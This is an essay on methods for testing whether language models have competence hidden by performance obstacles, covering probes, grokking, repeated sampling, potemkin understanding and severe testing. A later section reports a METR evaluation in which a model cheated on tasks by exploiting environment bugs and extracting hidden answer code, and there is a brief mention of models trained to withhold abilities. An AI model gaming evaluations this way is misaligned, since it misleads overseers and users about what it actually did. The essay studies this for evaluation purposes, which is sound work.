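Researchers test whether a model uses what a probe can decode by changing the model's hidden states and observing its output. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, base their definition of competence on this method. Suppose the task is to name a larger category, as in "orangutans are primates". The task depends on the relation between the two words, not on whether "orangutans" is plural. A competent model's answer should therefore change when researchers alter its representation of the relation, but not when they alter its representation of the plural.

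Harding and Sharadin's test for trying applies the same idea to prompts. To apply it to hidden states, Davies and colleagues train a probe to detect a property, adjust the hidden state slightly until the probe's output changes, and then run the remaining layers on the adjusted state as usual. If the probe has found the wrong property, this test can also give a misleading result.

Removing information completely can be hard. In earlier experiments with BERT, researchers erased a property, such as part of speech, from the early layers so that linear probes could no longer find it there, but later layers often contained it again. Davies and colleagues think BERT had probably also stored the property in a form that linear probes miss. So if a model's output stays the same after such an erasure, the model may still have used the information.

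The opposite mistake is also possible. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that changing a hidden state can alter a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A tiny network shows how. It has three internal numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and is supposed to repeat its input:

output = 2*b* + *c*

Both *a* and *c* are copies of the input, and *b* is always 0. An input of 3 gives an output of 3. The value of *a* doesn't affect the output because it isn't in the formula, and *b* has no effect because it never changes.

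Suppose a researcher believes that the sum of *a* and *b* represents the input. The sum is 3 in this run and 5 when the input is 5. To test the idea, the researcher adds 1 to each number, which raises the sum to 5. This makes *a* equal to 4 and *b* equal to 1, so the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The experiment seems to confirm that the network uses the sum, but the network normally gets its answer from *c* alone.

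The researcher could find the mistake by setting *a* and *b* to zero, because the output would still be 3. An intervention that produces the right behaviour is therefore more convincing if disabling the same part also removes the behaviour in cases where the model normally succeeds. The source of the answer also matters. The researcher took the 5 from another run, so getting 5 as output isn't evidence that the network had worked it out.

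### A network that learns to add

The cleanest known case of masked competence comes from networks much smaller than today's language models, trained to do modular addition. This works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions. They trained it on about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

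The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. Much later in training, its score on new pairs rose quite suddenly. When Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart, they found that it treated numbers as rotations. It turned each of the two numbers, *x* and *y*, into an angle, combined the angles, and scored every possible answer *z* with a sum of terms like this one:

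cos(2π*k*(*x* + *y* − *z*)/113)

Here *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the angle grows. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when *z* is the right answer. On the 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, answering 2 to 9 + 5 gives an angle of exactly one turn and a score of 1. Answering 3 gives eleven-twelfths of a turn and a score of 0.87. The network used several values of *k*, which widens the gap between the right answer's score and the others. The method works for every pair, including pairs the network has never seen.

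Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier versions of the network and kept only the part of the output that came from these rotations. This filtered output was improving while the full network was still failing on new pairs. The network was already developing the general method, but memorised answers were interfering with its output. Later training, in a stage the researchers called cleanup, removed the memorised answers, and the full network began to succeed.

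This is Millière and Rathkopf's main example of interference, and it is unusually clear because researchers can write the general method as a formula and know what interfered with it. The filter reveals the method in the earlier network without retraining it, so new training can't have supplied the ability. The same filter didn't help when the network had only memorised, which suggests that the filter wasn't providing the answers itself.

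However, Nanda and colleagues knew which rotations to keep only because they had studied the finished network. The network was also still developing its method for part of the time that memorised answers masked it, so its competence during that period was also incomplete.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that a trained network can have more than one method for modular addition. One adds the angles, as above. Another places the two numbers on a circle and uses the direction of the point halfway between them. This works badly when the numbers are on nearly opposite sides, because the halfway point is close to the centre and has no clear direction. Using several values of *k* helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite for one value usually aren't for another.

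Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a cruder method of this kind could interfere with a better one in the same network, though they present this as a possibility and not as a measured loss. The earlier stage in Nanda's network is the better example of hidden competence, because a network that gets nearly every new pair right has very little hidden competence left.

### From a small network to a large model

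It is much harder to tell a general method from a collection of memorised answers in a large language model than in a network trained to do arithmetic on a clock with 113 positions. The clock has only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so researchers can test all of them, and they know which pairs the network saw in training. Nobody can list every question in law or medicine, and outsiders often don't know what a large model's training data contained.

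Researchers also rarely have a formula for what they are looking for in a large model. If they build a filter by training it on correct answers, the filter may learn to produce those answers itself. And there may be no later version of the model without the interference, so they can't check their guess about the mechanism against a working network. In the belief stories, which are a more typical case, changing the hidden states to offset the effect of "thinks" improved some of the model's answers and made others worse, which is far from uncovering a working mechanism.

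Even a complete circuit for addition would not settle whether a model can add if later layers always cancelled the circuit's result, since the model as a whole would never add correctly. The same question arises for facts that models never write, because Gekhman and colleagues' probe, not the model, put the right answer first. Strictly, they showed that the models store information from which a trained probe can pick out the answer.

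It is more reasonable to describe information in a model's internal states as the model's own competence if that information affects what the model does in some ordinary situation. The model might reject a wrong answer when someone asks about it, or complete the right answer when given its first token. Experiments have found effects like these for many facts. If a mechanism has no effect on the output for any prompt that researchers try, "unused information" or "unused circuit" describes it better than "competence".

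### What would count against hidden competence

Evidence from a model's internal states can contradict a claim of hidden competence if its defenders specify which mechanism is present and what is blocking it. Suppose they say that a memorised answer is overriding a sound method. If researchers disable the memorised answer and the model still fails on new problems, that explanation is wrong. The result is stronger if the researchers also show that disabling it did not damage the rest of the model, for example by testing its other abilities.

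An explanation of the model's successes that doesn't involve the competence would also count against the claim. For example, researchers might find that a model answers sums by looking up common pairs of digits in a learned table, and that its accuracy falls to the level of guessing when they disable the table. A defender of the claim could still suppose that the model has a second, general method, but the successes would no longer be a reason to believe so.

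Failing to find an answer in a model's internal states is less conclusive than finding one. Villuri and colleagues describe a task in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and a small model judges a statement about where it ends up. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone didn't indicate whether a statement was true. For paths of four to six moves, a probe of the model's internal states ranked a true statement above a false one 58% of the time, and the model's output preference did so 54% of the time, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. For paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 70%. Because the probe did better on the shorter paths, its poor result on the longer ones is some evidence that the model had not worked out the answer.

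But these were linear probes, and the model could hold the information in a form that such probes can't detect. Gekhman and colleagues call the space of possible internal scores "vast" and tried only one kind, which was enough for their purpose because a single success shows that the information exists. The claim that some internal score would reveal the answer is as hard to refute as the claim that some prompt would. More powerful probes don't solve the problem, because in a logic or arithmetic task, a probe with enough power and training could compute the answer from the question and succeed even if the model had no competence.

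As with prompting and training, a failed search is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same search usually succeeds in models trained to withhold one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a search finds the ability in 80% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of models that don't. If the probability that a model has the ability was 50% before the search, a failed search lowers it to about 17%. If the search finds only 30% of real cases, the probability falls only to about 42%. The detection rate in the trained models may not apply to other models, because an ability that researchers have taught a model to withhold may be easier to find than one that training has hidden by accident.

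## Whether errors look like slips or like missing knowledge

Outsiders can't examine the internal states of a closed model, but they can ask it the same question many times and compare its mistakes. Someone who knows how to add but loses concentration gets a sum wrong now and then, and not always in the same way, while someone who never learned to carry gets the same sums wrong every time. If a model has a competence but sometimes slips, its errors should also be occasional and varied. Psychologists developed this idea during a dispute about whether people are rational.

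### Are people irrational or just careless?

*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. They showed people four cards with half of each covered, and asked which hidden halves they needed to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. People needed to uncover the card that showed a circle on the left and the card that showed no circle on the right, because a circle hidden on the left of the second card would break the rule. Only five of 128 university students chose correctly. The others tended to choose both cards that showed circles, or only the one with a circle on the left. When people who had chosen only that card uncovered the one with no circle on the right and found a circle on its left, many agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they hadn't needed to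 see it.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2008), thought that psychologists risked underestimating people's ability to reason. As Stich reconstructs his argument, we learn what counts as good reasoning by collecting people's intuitions about particular inferences and building the simplest theory that fits most of them. Psychologists build a theory of people's reasoning competence from the same intuitions in the same way. The two theories must therefore be identical, so experiments can never show that normal people's competence is faulty. Cohen accepted that people often reason badly, but he attributed their errors to performance, much as Chomsky did with slips of the tongue.

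Cohen answered that if psychologists found a different competence, the standard of good reasoning would have to change to fit it. No observation could contradict a claim defended this way. Stich objected that people may differ in how they reason, just as speakers of French and Korean differ in their grammar. Cohen's method would then produce several standards, with no way to choose between them.

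Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested the empirical part of this view. If every mistake is a momentary lapse, they reasoned, then doing badly on one task should not predict doing badly on another. They gave students a set of reasoning tests, including a version of the card problem. Another test asked whether a conclusion follows even when it is hard to believe, as in "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Whales walk." Scores on different tests typically correlated at about 0.25 to 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Hitchcock (2000) notes one exception among four of the tests, where scores for statistical reasoning and for judging arguments had no significant correlation.

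Stanovich and West also compared the scores with results on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The correlations ranged in strength from 0.17 to 0.47, and reached 0.55 when the researchers combined seven tests into one score. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* later put the usual correlation between intelligence and tests of probabilistic or scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. A few errors, such as overconfidence in one's knowledge, had almost no relation to ability.

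These results refute the claim that all reasoning errors are random lapses. Some still could be, since a correlation of 0.4 means that scores on one test account for only 16% of the variation in scores on the other. Scores could also correlate even if every mistake were a lapse, because some people may concentrate less well than others and so slip more often on every test.

Cohen's argument about standards also holds, because it never depended on how errors are distributed. He could still attribute errors to a lasting limit, such as a small working memory, which he sometimes counted as a cause of performance errors. Stanovich and West put such limits in a separate category, because a lasting limit should cause the same difficulty when someone retakes the test.

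### Asking a model nine times

It is hard to give a person the same question again, because people remember their answers. A language model has no memory of the last attempt if the tester starts a new conversation, so the tester can draw many answers and take the most common one. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of slipping on each attempt, independently of the others. Out of nine attempts, the majority is right as long as no more than four are slips:

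P(majority right) = Σ C(9, *i*) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8⁹⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.98, with *i* running from 0 to 4

Voting therefore raises the model's score from 80% to 98%. Now suppose another model also scores 80% but always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong. It answers those questions wrong on all nine attempts, so voting leaves its score at 80%.

Voting can lower a score. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine attempts is right only about 27% of the time. But if the wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, 40% is usually enough for the right answer to be the most common. Unlike pass@k, voting doesn't require anyone to recognise the right answer among the attempts.

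If a model's failures are random slips, the right answer should win a vote across repeated samples. Testing this requires sampling at a temperature above zero. For long answers such as Tower of Hanoi solutions, where a small chance of error on each move adds up, it makes more sense to vote on one move at a time.

### Correct definitions and failed uses

Some failures look strange because the model has just explained the thing it gets wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then had to complete a poem with a word that rhymed with "out", and chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it said they don't.

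Exams work for people, according to Mancoridis and colleagues, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. If *f* is any way that a person might interpret a concept, and *f*\* is the correct way, then *S* is a keystone when:

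*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* implies that *f* = *f*\*

A model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer every question in the keystone correctly and still get other uses of the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding".

They tested seven models released in 2024 or early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, treating a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could recognise examples, produce one to order, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. Error rates for recognising examples ran from about 24% for DeepSeek-R1 to 33% for Qwen2-VL, compared with 50% for guessing. Error rates ran from 23% to 62% for producing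 examples and from 29% to 52% for editing, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest on both.

Another of their results suggests that these errors were not all random slips. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they estimated that it would then answer ten questions about the concept's use all correctly in 19% of cases. The estimate rose to 40% for concepts where the model had also passed four earlier questions about use. If each answer had the same independent chance of a slip, passing those four questions would not change the chance of answering the next ten correctly. The errors therefore seem to be concentrated in particular concepts, although stronger models may account for part of the rise if they passed the first four questions more often.

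Mancoridis and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicts itself. They asked it for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. Their incoherence score is the rate of contradiction, doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing. Scores ran from 0.02 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, so the models contradicted themselves in 1% to 32% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models hold conflicting notions of the same concept.

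A defender of hidden competence could instead argue from the same result that GPT-4o had the information it needed to reject "soft", since it correctly answered that "soft" and "out" don't rhyme. A tester could settle whether "soft" was a slip by giving GPT-4o the unfinished poem nine times and checking whether its most common choice rhymes.

Hidden competence is harder to defend in the case of DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself only about 2% of the time yet failed 52% of the editing tasks. This looks more like a stable misunderstanding than a series of slips. However, a model that chooses its own example can pick an easy one, and recognising an easy example later is a weak test.

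Mancoridis and colleagues used a more automatic procedure. They had nine models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. To catch models that approve of everything, they also had the models write some answers that were slightly wrong on purpose. The grades disagreed with the intended result about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong whenever the two disagree. But random slips could produce a similar figure. If a model slipped on 20% of its answers and, independently, on 20% of its grades, the two would disagree 32% of the time. Repeating each question and each grade several times and taking the majority result for each would show how much of the disagreement remains.

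A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that Mancoridis and colleagues gave no error rates for people. Students memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't reliably show that a person understands the concept either. The objection is serious because their argument depends on a difference between models and people that the study did not measure. The researchers do give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, and the critic also doubts that people would fail as often as the models.

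The critic also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. That is fair for recognising examples, but the critic also halves the figures for producing and editing examples, which the researchers had not doubled.

### How much of the error is random

None of these error rates shows how often the same mistake comes back. To measure that, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, but the same measurements bear on competence. They divide a model's average error on a question into two parts:

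error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the right answer and the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The reported measure is the share of total error that comes from variance, with both parts summed over all the questions. A share of 0 means the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time.

Their main measure compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale, but they found the same general pattern with squared differences, which are easier to work out by hand. Suppose a question has four options, and a model picks the right one, A, 80% of the time and B the rest of the time. If we write A as (1, 0, 0, 0), the model's average answer is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). The squared distance between the two is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which is the bias term. A right answer has a squared error of 0 and a wrong one has a squared error of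 2, so the average error is 0.4. The remaining 0.32, or 80% of the error, is variance.

The table applies this calculation to four imaginary models and compares the result with voting.

| Imaginary model | Score with one attempt | Score with nine votes | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks B instead of A on 20% of attempts at every question | 80% | 98% | 80% |
| Always picks B on the same fifth of the questions | 80% | 80% | 0% |
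| Picks B instead of A on 60% of attempts at every question | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| Guesses among four options | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Inconsistent mistakes do not show that a model has the competence, because half the error of a model that guesses at random is variance. A model that always gave each of four options a probability of 25% would have no variance, although it might know just as little. Voting across repeated answers separates slips from guesses more clearly, because it helps only when the right answer is the model's most common one.

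Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, variance accounted for a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts, but accuracy was about the same, so the wrong answers in the longer attempts were presumably more scattered.

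Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall on a test of general knowledge. On easy questions, the share of error that came from variance fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, that share tended to rise because bias fell faster than variance, though the trend was noisy. The trend was clearer in small transformers trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, where bias again fell faster than variance as the models grew.

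The results on the hard questions give defenders of hidden competence some support, because a fixed misconception would have produced bias. But a model that has no idea of the answer may also respond differently each time. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, so the variance comes from both the examples and random sampling. When unhelpful examples lead to an error, defenders and critics could disagree about whether the examples were an obstacle or the model's sensitivity to them shows a lack of competence.

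The researchers also tried averaging. They drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options, in groups of up to 32 answers. With *E* answers in a group, the error should be:

error = bias² + variance / *E*

The measurements followed this formula: variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and bias stayed the same. In the example with A and B, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.32 to 0.01 and leave the bias term at 0.08. The bias remains because the average still gives B a probability of 20%, but A, the correct answer, is still the most probable option and would win a vote. Bias in this sense can therefore remain even when a vote gives the right answer.

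### Obstacles that cause the same mistake every time

When a model's most common answer across repeated attempts is consistently wrong, random slips can't explain the error. The model may lack the competence, or something may interfere with it on every attempt. For example, tokenization splits "strawberry" the same way each time, so a model may keep making the same mistake when it counts the letters.

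The card problem may be a human example. Wason and Johnson-Laird's students kept making the same few mistakes, which rules out momentary lapses. In another experiment that Stich describes, people had to check envelopes against the rule that a sealed one must have a fivepenny stamp. The logic was the same, but 22 of 24 people got it right. The abstract cards may have kept people from using a competence they had, or people may have relied on what they knew about the post and not needed the logic. An everyday problem with an unfamiliar rule would help distinguish these explanations.

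Anyone who attributes a model's errors to a fixed obstacle should be able to predict which questions it will get wrong. If tokenization causes the model to miscount letters, errors should be more common when the letter being counted shares a token with others than when it stands alone, even in words of the same length. The same words should cause trouble in other tasks that depend on spelling, such as writing them backwards. Separating the letters should make the correct count the most common answer across repeated attempts. If the model instead doesn't know how to count, it should do no better with a row of separate letters or a list of names.

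Tokens can hide rhymes and syllables as well as letters, so tokenization could plausibly explain some of the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found, including GPT-4o's failure to complete a haiku with the required number of syllables. But GPT-4o also correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked. The models also misapplied concepts from game theory and psychology. Tokenization gives no reason to expect special difficulty with any of these, so a defender of hidden competence would have to find another obstacle and say which questions it should affect.

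## What a testable competence claim must state

A defender who blames tokenization for a model's errors and says which questions it should affect has made a claim that could turn out to be wrong. But the defender can still decide after seeing the results how large an improvement counts. To prevent this, defenders need to follow Gilestro's rule for sceptics and fix their criteria in advance. For a claim of hidden competence, that means stating the following before the test:

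- the competence, with the system and the range of tasks it covers
- the obstacle that hides it
- a sign of the obstacle other than the failure it is supposed to explain
- the change that should remove the obstacle
- how much that change should raise the score
- a control, meaning a task or model that should not benefit in the same way
- the result that would make the defender give up the claim

### A weak claim and its testable version

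In the dispute about analogies in shuffled alphabets, a weak claim would be "GPT-4 can reason by analogy, but poor counting gets in the way." This doesn't specify which analogies GPT-4 can solve, how badly it counts, or what score would show that it can't reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu were more definite, since they tested their explanation with a code tool. The table gives a testable version of the weak claim, with invented scores.

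| What to state | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Competence and range | Without tools, GPT-4 can solve letter-string problems that use steps of two in a shuffled alphabet |
| Obstacle | It has trouble finding the letter two places further on |
| Independent sign | Asked only for that letter, it is wrong at least 30% of the time |
| Change | The prompt lists the letters one, two and three places after each letter |
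| Expected gain | From 40 correct answers out of 100 to at least 70, on new problems |
| Control | Problems with steps of one gain less than half as much |
| Giving up | The defender drops the claim if GPT-4 gets fewer than 55 right |

Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 could name the next letter every time. This independent sign rules out part of the weak claim, because trouble finding letters can't explain the model's failures on problems with steps of one. Those problems therefore make a good control. If the list of letters helps as much on them as on the other problems, it must help in some other way, perhaps by reminding the model to use the new alphabet. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell calls control experiments for rival explanations perhaps the most important principle of evaluation, and complains that AI researchers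 largely ignore it.

A score between 55 and 70 would leave the matter undecided. A score outside that range would be informative, because a model that can solve 70% of such problems would get fewer than 55 out of 100 right less than once in 1,000 tests. If GPT-4 does score below 55, its defender may still propose another obstacle, but that is a new claim that must be tested on new problems, and the original failure still counts.

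The claim also has to name the system it is about. Harding and Sharadin point out that companies often surround a model with content filters and hidden instructions, so a failure may come from the filter rather than the model. Gilestro separates five things that people call language models, ranging from base models to finished products with tools and memory. He makes his strongest claims about systems built around a model and very few about base models.

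Choosing the range also takes care. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether someone can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the test uses only Yuan dynasty vases, success is evidence about Ming vases only as far as the two kinds are alike. Likewise, results on letter-string analogies are weak evidence about analogies between stories or legal cases. One check is whether different tests of the same supposed ability give similar results.

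### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on severe testing. On this account, results that agree with a claim support it only if the test would probably have turned out differently had the claim been false.

In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo describes how the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues applied this idea in 2023 to neural networks that recognise images. Because these networks are about as accurate as people, many researchers suppose that the networks recognise objects in a similar way to people. In one experiment, people and networks learned to classify objects from labelled examples. The categories depended on how an object's parts were arranged, such as which part was above another, but nobody told the learners this. Both did well on new objects with a familiar arrangement.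 When the researchers kept the parts but swapped their positions, people changed their answers and the networks didn't.

Without the swap, the researchers would have found agreement whether the networks had learned the arrangement or only the parts. Critics of hidden competence also need severe tests, because a model's failure is weak evidence of incompetence if a competent model would have failed too, as with the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

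Bowers gives a more recent example in a comment on Mayo's post. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, predicted people's held-out responses better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and colleagues changed the materials and found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. In a reaction-time task, it also responded accurately after one millisecond, or after whatever time they asked for.

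Bowers says an editor at *Nature* declined to publish this, partly on the grounds that Centaur shouldn't be expected to match people in extreme situations. That limit would be fair if Centaur's developers had stated it beforehand, though limited short-term memory hardly seems an extreme case for a model of human memory. Another journal objected that the result might change with different training data. Bowers replied that the published model still fails, which is the right answer when the claim is about that model. He thinks journals discourage severe tests because reviewers prefer studies in which networks turn out to resemble people.

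It can be hard to tell which results come from severe tests. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, 2025) discusses experiments that train models on invented languages with unnatural rules. Some researchers took the models' trouble with these languages as a sign of human-like biases. Bowers and Mitchell object that the hardest language consisted of randomly shuffled words, so it had no structure to learn and any learner would struggle with it, whatever its biases. They give more weight to the finding that models learned several other impossible languages, including partly reversed ones, about as easily as real ones.

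Their reasoning about the shuffled words is sound, but they go too far in saying that these studies falsify language models as models of human language. Wang and Ma's small models did have more trouble with reversed English than with ordinary English. The argument also assumes that children could not easily learn the languages that models learned, and nobody can test that assumption by raising a child on such a language.

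### What a flexible claim gives up

A small calculation shows how much support a claim can earn from a test. (Mayo herself judges methods by how often they would catch an error, and doesn't assign probabilities to claims.) Suppose the odds that a model has a competence are even, and that a model without it has a 0.1 chance of passing the test. One defender makes a definite claim, that a model with the competence would pass with a probability of 0.9. Another wants room for excuses and puts the probability at only 0.5. If *s* is the probability that a competent model passes, then starting from even odds:

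P(competent | pass) = *s* / (*s* + 0.1)

P(competent | fail) = (1 − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) + 0.9)

Suppose there are 200 models, 100 of them competent, and 10 of the incompetent ones pass. If the definite claim is right, 90 competent models also pass, so competent models account for 90 of the 100 passes. Under the flexible claim, 50 competent models pass and 50 fail, so competent models account for 50 of the 60 passes and 50 of the 140 failures.

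| Claim | *s* | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Flexible | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Compatible with anything | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A failure counts less against the flexible claim than against the definite one, but a pass also counts less in its favor. The definite claim falls to 0.10 after one failure, while the flexible claim takes four independent failures to fall below that. The last row represents a defender who has an excuse for every failure. In that case competent models pass no more often than incompetent ones, so test results can't support the claim or count against it.

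A defender who predicts that a competent model will pass a test with probability 0.9 cannot keep that figure and also excuse a failure by calling the test unfair. If the test was unfair enough to excuse the failure, a competent model was never 90% likely to pass it, and the defender should have used a lower figure from the start. With the lower figure, any earlier success on the same kind of test also gives less support to the claim of competence.

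How much a pass supports the claim depends just as much on how likely an incompetent model is to pass. If that probability is 0.6 instead of 0.1, a pass raises the probability of even the definite claim only from 0.5 to 0.6. A tester can estimate how likely an incompetent model is to pass by giving the same help to models that lack the competence and measuring how often they pass.

### Reporting only what the model did

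Some of this trouble would disappear if researchers stopped talking about competence and reported only how a model performed under stated conditions. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended a general version of this view in 1927, arguing that a scientific concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are, on his view, strictly two concepts. Similarly, a language model's scores with two different prompts would be separate facts, and nobody would have to ask about an ability behind both.

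Success rates on specific tasks are more useful to a research manager than a verdict on whether agents "can do research." In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished real research tasks without help. It estimated that they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

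Strictly, the 79% rate describes only the tasks that agents have already attempted, so predicting from it requires an assumption. A manager who expects a similar rate next month assumes that something about the system will stay the same, and one who expects it at another company assumes more. A competence claim at least states such an assumption, so that someone can test it.

Predictions from one setting to another often fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to their success rates. It summarises each model's results as a time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that these tasks are too unlike real work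 to support predictions about the wider economy, because a program has to be able to score them, they involve no other agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR had already acknowledged these differences.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, which he had adjusted in the models' favour, and 41 times as long as Google's. He says forecasters should now rely on data from real work. Some of the gap arises because the human times come from METR's testers, who lack the background of a company's own experts. Those experts might work up to ten times as fast, but allowing for that would still leave a factor of three or four.

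Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust predictions of office performance based on benchmark scores. But reporting both scores doesn't explain why they differ. Someone might propose that agents fail at real tasks because the instructions are vague, and predict that their success rate would double if the researchers wrote fuller ones. That is a claim about a performance factor. If the prediction came true, users would know how to get better results, which they couldn't learn from the scores alone.

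### One set of runs, three time horizons

Even a plain report of performance requires deciding what counts as success. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

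METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures, as it usually does, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

Counting cheating as success measures how often Sol can get its work past the scoring program. Counting it as failure measures how often Sol does what the instructions ask, which matters more to most users. Neither measures how often Sol could have done the tasks honestly, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. Discarding the runs with cheating is an attempt to measure that, much like Harding and Sharadin's rule of counting only the attempts in which a model tries. It has the same weakness, since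 it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Someone who thinks 11 hours understates Sol's honest ability could make that claim testable by predicting how many of the long tasks Sol would complete legitimately once METR had closed the loopholes and reworded the instructions. If Sol then made honest attempts and failed, the lower figure of 11 hours would be closer to the truth.

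The scoring rule doesn't always matter this much. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when it counted cheating runs as failures and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted them as successes. METR could say the choice made no difference to its conclusions. Readers can only know whether the choice matters if testers publish the result under both rules.

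### Acting before the evidence is in

A test may leave the probability that a model has some ability at 0.36, or at 0.10, and a developer still has to decide what to do. For a dangerous ability, wrongly assuming that the model lacks it may be a far worse mistake than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it is 20 times as bad, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of the ability is above 1/21, or about 5%.

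If the definite claim starts at even odds, one failed test lowers its probability to 10%, so the safeguards should stay. A second independent failure lowers it to about 1%. The flexible claim would need six failures to fall below 5%. Vague claims about dangerous abilities therefore keep precautions in place long after a definite claim would have allowed someone to lift them.

For a hospital that wants a model to check prescriptions, crediting the model with an ability it lacks is the worse mistake. If the hospital requires a probability of 95%, a passed test that leaves the definite claim 90% probable is not enough, and the hospital can reasonably refuse to use the model. A cyber-security team with equally strong evidence that a model can hack would treat it as dangerous, but neither decision establishes what the model can do.

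OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI is treating all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and has added safeguards to match. OpenAI judged that none of them reached the same level in AI self-improvement. Developers can treat a model as capable for safety purposes without first establishing that it has the competence.

Gilestro means something different when he says the burden of proof has shifted. He argues that, given the accumulated evidence of intelligence in language models, anyone who denies it altogether must now justify that denial, though he admits this is his most contested claim. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't settle whether a model can do a particular task, because a model can be intelligent in his broad sense and still be unable to plan a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi.

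### When to stop looking

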